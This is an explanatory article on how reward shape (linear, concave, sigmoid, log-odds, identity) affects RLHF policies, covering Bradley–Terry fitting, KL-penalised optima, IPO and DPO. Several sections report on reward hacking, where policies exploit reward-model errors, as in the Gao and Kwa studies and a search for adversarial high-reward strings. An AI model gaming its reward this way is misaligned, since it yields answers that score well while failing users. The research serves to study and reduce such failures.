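# Linear and saturating rewards in learning from human preferences

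## How human comparisons become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. It is best known for its use in language models, the programs behind chatbots. People choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

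The reward is the number that guides this last step, and developers can compute it in different ways from the same human choices. A linear reward uses the score as it stands, so each extra point counts the same however good the answer already is. A saturating reward passes the score through a curve that flattens as the score rises, so further gains count for less.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, where RLHF dominates; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning deals largely with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. It has no external check on how much one more point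 of score is worth, so the form of the reward remains open.

### From choices to scores

Developers start with a model pretrained on a very large amount of text and fine-tune it on example answers that people have written. The result is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

A human judge then compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is worth checking a current source. The judge prefers the second answer, and that preference is the only label the reward model receives for the pair.

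Collecting choices between answers has advantages over collecting ideal answers or marks out of ten. Ideal answers are expensive to write, and for tone or politeness there is often no single correct one. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two candidates is much easier. As for marks, Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two is better.

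The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The fine-tuning stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so the choices are quite noisy. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters and a new last layer that outputs one number, which is called the raw score before it is transformed.

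To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ with raw scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

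The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0. If one answer has a score of 2.0 and the other −0.2, the difference is 2.2 and σ(2.2) is about 0.90, so nine people in ten should choose the answer with the higher score. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Each recorded pair adds a loss of −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). With the scores above, that loss is about 0.11 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.3 if they chose the other, so surprising choices change the model much more.

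*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. The assumptions are that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, another old model of comparisons with a slightly different curve. On this account the sigmoid describes how annotators vary. It is a separate, harder question whether a gap in scores also measures how much better one answer is than another.

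Sun and colleagues also point out that reward modelling has very few comparisons per answer. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots with the same formula had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, whereas in reward modelling a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore predicts a new answer's raw score from its text, not from a tally of wins, and the prediction can be wrong.

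### From scores to a policy

The last stage trains the policy to produce answers that earn a high reward, at a price for moving away from where it started. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy. In the general form that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give it, the aim is to maximise

E[u(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

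Here the utility function u turns a score into the reward used in training. In the standard recipe, u leaves the raw score r unchanged. The expectation E averages over prompts and the policy's answers. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely write. The penalty's strength is set by λ, which is written as β, γ or τ in some papers.

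The penalty exists because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgement and is most accurate near the answers it was fitted to. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. When a policy drifts too far, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse, which is called reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. InstructGPT's developers added their penalty to limit this. They trained the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a critic, a second network that predicts reward.

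This problem has a known exact solution. For each prompt the best policy is

π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the starting probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(u/λ), and rescale. The proof that Rafailov and colleagues set out takes only a few lines. Moving the utility inside the logarithm of the penalty turns the whole objective, for a given prompt, into λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π′). The policy has no influence on Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at π = π′.

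Rawat works through an example with two options, keeping an engine or replacing it. The starting policy gives keeping a probability of 0.6 and replacing 0.4, their rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, and λ is 0.5. The multipliers are then exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 4.43 and 0.15, and after rescaling, the new policy keeps the engine with probability 0.97. PPO on a real language model only approximates this solution, but the formula shows the direction in which training changes the policy.

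### Why the shape matters when the ranking does not change

Every increasing function of the score puts the answers in the same order, but the choice of function can still make a difference. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, because its purpose is to identify the good response. That is correct if someone samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is also correct for the objective above without the penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, and any increasing function gives the same top-scoring answer.

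With a penalty in place the order no longer settles the matter. Divide the formula for one answer by the formula for another, and Z(x) drops out:

π′(y₁|x)/π′(y₀|x) = exp((u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₀))/λ) · π₀(y₁|x)/π₀(y₀|x).

Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by an amount that depends on the gap between their utilities. Applying a curve that keeps the utilities in the same order but shrinks some gaps and stretches others therefore leads to a different policy.

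The slope of the curve, meaning how much u rises for one more point of score, gives a way to sort the possible shapes:

- A linear function has the same slope everywhere.
- A concave function has a slope that falls throughout, so each further point adds less than the one before. This is the mathematical form of diminishing returns.
- An S-shaped function is steepest in the middle and flat at both ends, like the sigmoid. It has diminishing returns only above its midpoint; below it, each further point adds more than the last.

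A saturating reward can be concave or S-shaped, since both flatten at high scores, but the two shapes differ at low scores. To see how, suppose three answers to one prompt have scores s of −2, 0 and 2, the starting policy gives each a probability of one third, and λ is 1. The three example curves below all have a slope of 1 at a score of 0.

| Utility function | Slope at −2, 0 and 2 | Final probability of the answers at −2, 0 and 2 |
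|---|---|---|
| Linear: s | 1, 1, 1 | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% |
| Concave: 2(1 − e^(−s/2)) | 2.72, 1, 0.37 | 0.7%, 21.9%, 77.4% |
| S-shaped: 4σ(s) − 2 | 0.42, 1, 0.42 | 3.8%, 17.2%, 79.0% |

All three rewards rank the answers identically, and all three policies favour the best one. But the concave reward leaves the least probability on the worst answer. It also raises the odds of the best answer over the middling one the least, multiplying them by 3.5, compared with 7.4 for the linear reward. The S-shaped reward flattens at both ends and leaves more than twice as much probability on the worst answer as the linear reward does.

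The scale of the utility matters as well as its shape. The formula contains only the ratio u/λ, so doubling the utility has the same effect as halving the penalty. A plain sigmoid spans at most one unit, while raw scores may span many. An experiment that compares a raw-score reward with a sigmoid reward at one value of λ therefore also compares strong training with weak training, and the shape of the curve may explain only part of any difference in results.

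### Two different jobs for a sigmoid

Sigmoids appear in both halves of the pipeline, which causes some confusion. Fitting the reward model normally involves a sigmoid that converts the difference between two answers' scores into a preference probability. This does not make the reward saturate, because the raw scores have no upper limit. The probability can approach 1 only if the gap between the scores grows without limit. A developer who then trains the policy on the raw scores is using a linear reward.

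A sigmoid in the utility function is applied to the score of a single answer after the reward model has been fitted. It changes how much each additional point adds to the policy's reward. The choice between linear and saturating rewards concerns this step.

Fitting and training are easy to mix up in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, because it merges them into one loss. The loss contains the logarithm of a sigmoid, and the sigmoid comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from an objective that still counts every point of score equally.

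### Why a curved reward needs a reference answer

Adding 100 to both scores in the earlier example changes 2.0 and −0.2 to 102.0 and 99.8, but the difference is still 2.2 and the predicted probability is still 0.90. More generally, the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons equally well if r(x, y) is replaced with r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any quantity that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore determine the differences between their scores but not their overall level, which can be shifted separately for each prompt. Rawat shows this in the engine example by working backwards from the trained policy to the rewards. The recovered rewards are 0.76 lower than the originals for an engine with low mileage and 0.10 higher for one with high mileage, but the differences between rewards for the same engine and all the preference probabilities are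 unchanged.

When the reward is linear, adding the same amount C(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. The shift multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, exp(C(x)/λ), and dividing by the normalizing constant Z(x) cancels that factor.

With a curved reward, adding a constant to every score changes the effect of training, as Wang and colleagues point out. For the pair with scores of 2.0 and −0.2, training with the concave curve from the table, again with λ = 1, multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by about 4.4. Adding 3 to both scores lowers that factor to 1.4, and subtracting 3 raises it to roughly 740. The linear reward gives 9.0 in all three cases. The human choices are also the same in all three, so the curve's effect would depend on an arbitrary constant in the fitted scores.

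Shifting all scores by one common constant is not enough. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, so that the contractors' example answers had an average score of 0 before reinforcement learning began. That settles the overall level, but one prompt's scores can still sit high on the curve and another's low. What a curved reward needs is an anchor for each prompt. Wang and colleagues, whose own proposal is a log-sigmoid curve, get one from a reference answer: another answer to the same prompt, whose score they subtract. The result is the centred score,

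r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

C(x) appears in both terms, so it cancels. Zero now means "as good as the reference answer". The choice of reference answer therefore affects training, because it determines where on the curve the policy's answers fall. With a weak reference, most of them fall on the flat upper part, where improvement adds almost no reward.

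## The raw score as reward: every gain counts the same

The Bradley–Terry model gives the linear reward, which is the raw score itself, a simple meaning in terms of human choices.

### Answers weighted by their odds

Take one prompt and a reference answer, and let p be the probability that a person prefers an answer y to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model p = σ(s), where s is the centred score of y. Solving for s gives

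s = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of the odds that y beats the reference. Putting this score into the formula for the best policy gives

π′(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ).

At λ = 1 the policy weights every answer by its odds of winning. An answer that wins half the time has odds of 1, and one that wins nine times in ten has odds of 9, so a rise in win rate from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the weight by 9. A weaker penalty raises the odds to a higher power, and at λ = 0.1 the same rise multiplies the weight by about 3.5 billion.

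| Probability of beating the reference | Centred score | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 9,999 | about 100 million |

The weight has no upper limit. Near p = 1 the odds are roughly 1/(1 − p), so every tenfold cut in the chance of losing multiplies the weight by about ten. The last step in the table raises the probability by less than one percentage point but multiplies the weight at λ = 1 by 101. Wang and colleagues object specifically to this unlimited growth, using the example of answers that win 99% and 99.9% of the time.

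The reward is linear only in the score. Its slope with respect to the probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. Above p = 0.5, each further percentage point therefore adds more reward than the one before.

Real training falls short of this solution, so the odds formula is a good guide to the direction in which training pushes a policy but not to how far the policy gets. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimated the highest average score that any policy could reach at each KL divergence from the starting model, for one summarisation task and one safety task. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to that limit. PPO recovered only a fraction of the possible gain, as did GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares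 answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic.

### The case for leaving the score alone

A linear reward needs no assumptions beyond those already in the fitted model. Developers don't have to choose a curve, decide where it should bend, or supply a reference answer. The reference answer is unnecessary because shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount makes no difference when the reward is linear.

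The linear reward also keeps separating good answers from slightly better ones. If one answer beats the reference 95% of the time and another 98%, their odds are 19 and 49, so at λ = 1 the linear reward favours the second by a factor of 2.6. If the reward were the probability itself, the factor would be exp(0.03), or 1.03. As a policy improves, more of its answers fall in this range, and a reward that flattens there gives it little to learn from. That is a loss only if the reward model can distinguish such answers.

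Meta's developers used log-odds as the reward when they trained the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). They had one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and a sigmoid put both scores between 0 and 1. They used the safety score for prompts tagged as likely to draw unsafe answers and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They then converted the chosen score to log-odds by reversing the sigmoid with the logit function, log(z/(1 − z)), which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6. Finally, they "whitened" the results, which normally means shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

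The paper's reasons are practical: more stable training and a proper balance with the KL penalty. Neither reason concerns how much a further improvement is worth to a user, and the explanation includes no comparison with the sigmoid scores. Whitening keeps the reward linear in the raw score, so it affects the best policy only as a change in λ would.

Even after this balancing, the penalty was weak in theory. Meta set λ to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. At 0.01, an extra standard deviation of reward would multiply an answer's odds by e^100 in the exact solution, a 44-digit number that no policy gets near. Meta ran PPO for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the stopping point probably mattered at least as much as the penalty.

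*Llama 2* is also a limited precedent for linear rewards, because the developers used only rejection sampling until the fourth version of the models. They drew several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned on it. This procedure depends only on the order of the scores, so the return to log-odds could affect only the PPO stage that followed.

### What an error in the score does

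The policy's exponential weighting also applies to the reward model's mistakes. If the model overrates an answer by e points, the answer's weight rises by a factor of exp(e/λ). A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller λ, therefore magnifies the same mistake. A one-point error multiplies the weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the true reward that a policy loses by training on an imperfect score, in which the error appears only through this exponential.

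Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study a small neural reward model theoretically in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. They point out that a low average error on the starting policy's answers does not guarantee a good policy, because the exponential can amplify mild errors where the scores are high. Their proofs assume that rewards have an upper limit, so they do not cover unbounded rewards.

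Comparisons also constrain the reward model least at high scores. Suppose people nearly always prefer one answer to another. The fitting loss for that pair is about 0.007 if the model puts the gap between them at 5 points and about 0.00005 if it puts the gap at 10, so the data hardly distinguish the two models. But at λ = 1, the 5-point gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by 148 and the 10-point gap by about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue more generally that the error in a learned score can grow without limit even when the Bradley–Terry loss is as low as possible. They would rather change how developers train reward models, for example by recording how strongly people prefer an answer.

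### How overoptimisation grows with distance

Researchers had often seen policies exploit such errors before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) carefully measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Most later work builds on their measurement. Measuring true quality at many points in training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they instead treated the scores of a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the truth.

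Gao and colleagues took 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They set a tenth aside for validation and fitted "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

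R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Broadly, α governs the rise and β the decline. Setting the slope to zero shows what the curves imply. For best-of-n the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point the trained policy is worse than the one it started from.

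Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The researchers are more cautious about the reinforcement learning curve near zero divergence, where the formula gives an infinite slope.

Larger reward models lowered β smoothly, so policies trained against them could move further from their starting point before the gold score began to fall. Training the reward models on more comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, since it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

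In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score it could reach at a given distance. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward's shape, although it is often taken as evidence against linear rewards. Overoptimisation also appeared with best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the reward's shape could affect the path PPO took but not which policy was optimal. The underlying problem was that the proxy ranked unusual answers incorrectly. Gao and colleagues suggest this can happen when longer answers are better throughout the training data, because the reward model may then keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.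 A saturating reward can weaken the incentive to produce such answers, but it cannot correct their ranking.

People sometimes choose answers that only appear to meet their needs. An experiment with a gold model also cannot detect this, because it treats the labels as the truth.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits GPT-4-judged win rates for DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

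Another defence is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced points along the way would add β · d · log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay constant and the distances add together. *Llama 2* offers some support. Its developers checked their scores against a second reward model trained on more varied public data and saw no divergence from human preferences. They suspected that their repeated rounds of new comparisons had helped.

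### When a KL penalty cannot contain the error

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score declined gradually. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a more drastic failure, in which the reward grows without limit while the policy hardly changes and its answers are on average no better than before. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

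They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The result then depends on how common very large errors are. An error has a light tail if the chance that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential as t grows, which is true of the normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than every exponential.

With heavy tails, a policy can buy a high average reward very cheaply. Kwa and colleagues raise the total probability of all answers with rewards above t to c/t. These answers alone then contribute at least c to the average reward, while the KL divergence is roughly

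(c/t) · log((c/t) / q(t)),

where q(t) is the starting policy's probability of exceeding t. Suppose c is 10 and t is one million, so that one answer in 100,000 is extreme. If q(t) falls like 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If q(t) falls like e^(−t), it is about 10 nats. Pushing t higher drives the first cost towards zero and leaves the second where it is.

The exact solution also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant Z(x), the starting policy's average of exp(u/λ), is then infinite however large λ is. No policy is best, since another always scores higher. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one, nearly all of a high-scoring policy's reward can be error.

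The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case true value might grow too. They also prove that if error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without bound.

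If a reward is bounded, with its highest and lowest possible values differing by B, the best policy can multiply the probability of any answer by at most exp(B/λ). For a plain sigmoid, B is 1, so the limit is about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. An answer that the starting policy would almost never write therefore stays rare, however high its reward. A bad answer that the reward model scores near the maximum can still become more likely, but only up to this limit.

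The bound has to apply to each answer's reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward makes the problem worse when tails are heavy. Once the average is high, the policy can gain little except by reducing its KL penalty, which it does by relying on ever rarer and more extreme answers.

Kwa and colleagues give what may be the best argument against bounding the reward. A trading system's profits really do have heavy tails, and if its developers squeeze them into a fixed range, the system has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. This worry seems smaller for chatbot answers, though the comparisons alone don't establish that.

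Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Random strings of tokens gave one ambiguous result. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for strings with high rewards. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. That gain is very small for so much divergence, so these models showed no sign of the catastrophic case, although a stronger search might have found strings with higher rewards.

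If light tails are typical, heavy tails do not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, because the features that earn an answer an undeserved score may also make it bad. They sketch a case in which errors have light tails and average zero but affect only mediocre answers, so selecting for ever higher reward yields mediocre answers. Overoptimisation of raw scores can therefore occur without heavy tails, and a bounded reward that prevents the catastrophic case may not prevent this more ordinary one.

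### Raw scores in experiments from 2026

The problem persists with newer models and algorithms. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained small models with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO. It subtracts the average score for a group of answers to the same prompt from each raw score, so the result is still linear in the score. A larger reward model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the bigger policies, served as the gold standard and compared the trained policy's answers with reference answers written by people.

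The effect of training on raw scores depended on the task. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, it lowered the win rate of both policies, from 37.8% to 26.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 47.9% to 42.3% for one with 3 billion. On summarising Reddit posts, it raised the average win rate of all four policies, in one case from 35.6% to 89.9%. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by the gold-standard win rate, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the losses.

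They also tracked the smallest summarisation policy during training. Its gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers had dropped towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

The remedy proposed by Ono and colleagues leaves the reward linear. Dr.GRPO makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group average and less likely if it is below. Ono and colleagues estimate how small a change to the reward model's last layer would move an answer to the other side of the average, and they shrink or even reverse the update for answers that would switch easily. This raised the final win rate of the smallest summarisation policy from 21% to 60%, and those of the two AlpacaFarm policies to 48.6% and 50.8%. A developer can evidently recover much of the lost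 quality without applying a curve to the reward, which matters for any claim that a curve prevents reward hacking. The method did not replace the KL penalty, though. With λ at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed whether or not the method was used.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their theoretical model the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain is at most

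√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

standard deviations of quality, where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The term with M has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, a policy knows nothing about the quality of the others, and the best of many normal draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

Aouad and colleagues updated the experiment by Gao and colleagues, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the peak gold score followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), and a statistical test could not distinguish the two fits, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with the exact exponential weighting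 of raw scores, applied to 8,192 stored answers per prompt. They did not train a policy or use human labels.

On this account, more data allows only a little more optimization. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. The upper bound applies to every policy that learns from the same comparisons, whatever function of the score it trains on. In this model, a saturating reward could help a policy get closer to the bound or avoid the decline beyond the peak, but it could not raise the bound.

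## The preference probability as reward: IPO and InfAlign

With a linear reward, each percentage point of win probability counts for more as that probability approaches 1. Developers who find this disproportionate can use the probability itself as the reward, so that each percentage point counts the same. This reward saturates as the score rises, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### One objective with a choice of curve

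Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out an objective that covers both rewards. It applies a function Ψ, which must never decrease, to preference probabilities:

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a person prefers y to y′. The policy in training writes y, and a fixed comparison policy μ writes y′. Azar and colleagues call this Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. An answer's utility is then an average over all the opponents it might meet,

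u(y) = E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))], with y′ drawn from μ,

and the best policy again multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(u/λ).

The log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), recovers standard training if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The log-odds of y against y′ are then r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ gives the raw score r(y) minus a constant, which does not affect the best policy. DPO has the same optimum.

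This equivalence holds only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that preferences fit the model exactly when, for every three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A sum to zero. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Each has odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of A beating C would have to be 16 to 1, or about 94%. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no set of scores reproduces the preferences, even though the ranking is clearly A, then B, then C.

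Setting Ψ to the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). The utility of an answer is then its average probability of beating an answer from μ, which has a clear meaning whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. If that model holds and μ always produces the same reference answer, the utility is the sigmoid of the centred score.

### When one answer always wins

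The two functions differ most when people are unanimous. Suppose there are only two answers, y₁ and y₂, and everyone prefers y₁. Suppose also that the starting policy and μ both choose each answer with probability 1/2.

The log-odds of y₁ over y₂ are infinite, so the best policy gives y₂ a probability of zero at any λ, even when the KL penalty is very large.

Under the identity function, y₁ meets a copy of itself half the time, which counts as a win probability of 0.5, and meets y₂ the other half, when it always wins. Its utility is therefore 0.75, and that of y₂ is 0.25. The gap of 0.5 gives

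π′(y₁) = σ(0.5/λ),

which is 0.62 at λ = 1, 0.99 at λ = 0.1 and 0.51 at λ = 10. The penalty works as intended.

Part of this contrast comes from scale and not from shape. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability p, the utility gap is p − 0.5 under the identity function and log(p/(1 − p)) under log-odds. Near p = 0.5 the log-odds gap grows four times as fast, so at equal λ the identity function trains the policy more gently even on close calls. Dividing λ by four removes that difference and leaves only the effect of the curve:

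| Probability that y₁ beats y₂ | Final probability of y₁: log-odds, λ = 1 | Identity, λ = 1 | Identity, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

At matched strength, the two policies are almost the same up to a preference of 80% and diverge only as people approach unanimity. Which policy is better then depends on why people agree. If they agree because y₂ names the wrong president, the log-odds policy is better, since the other policy still writes y₂ 12% of the time.

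But apparent unanimity often comes from small samples. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% in a small sample. With three judges, this would happen about half the time. In typical preference data, most pairs have only one judgement, so their observed share is either 0 or 1, and a method that takes the observed share as the true preference will treat those pairs as certain.

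A separate reward model offers some protection because regularisation keeps its scores finite even when the judgements in the data all favour the same answer. Azar and colleagues suggest that this explains why standard RLHF is more robust in practice than DPO, which has no separate reward model to regularise. The two-answer example is therefore a stronger argument against DPO than against training on raw scores in general.

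### Learning from single choices

A developer could estimate each answer's average win probability and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, as DPO does. They define

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π₀(y)/π₀(y′)),

which measures how far training has raised the log-odds of writing y instead of y′. For the best policy, h must equal (u(y) − u(y′))/λ for every pair. The utilities are unknown, but each recorded choice is a noisy observation of a preference. Azar and colleagues prove that fitting h to single choices by least squares has the same solution as fitting it to the true utility gaps, as long as both answers are independent draws from μ. Counting each pair once in each order then leads to the IPO loss. Up to a constant factor, a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l contributes

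(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2λ))².

The DPO loss for the same pair is −log σ(λh), which keeps falling as h grows, so training on a pair with a consistent winner never reaches a minimum. The IPO loss has its minimum at h = 1/(2λ) and rises beyond it.

Every recorded choice has the same target, whether the judge found it narrow or clear. Strength of preference affects the average target only when choices conflict. If y₁ wins 80% of many judgements, 80% of the targets for h are 1/(2λ) and 20% are −1/(2λ). Their average is 0.3/λ, which is the utility gap of 0.8 − 0.5 divided by λ. With one judgement per pair, the policy can recover such averages only by generalising across similar prompts and answers.

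The guarantee also requires μ to cover the same answers as the starting policy. Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, of which μ produces only two. The loss fixes the ratio of those two answers' probabilities but doesn't constrain the third, so infinitely many policies minimise it. The assumption is doubtful for the many preference datasets that contain answers from other models.

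### Toy problems and language models

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on tiny problems with no prompts and three or four possible answers. In one problem, each pair of answers was compared once, and a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They trained a policy for 18,000 steps with each loss and repeated the experiment ten times. DPO moved towards always choosing a at every λ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform starting policy when the penalty was strong. DPO also drove the probability of an answer with no recorded wins towards zero at every λ, whereas IPO lowered it only gradually as the penalty weakened.

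These runs confirm the theory, but they involve only a few choices and training to convergence. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can limit overfitting, and they leave language models to future work.

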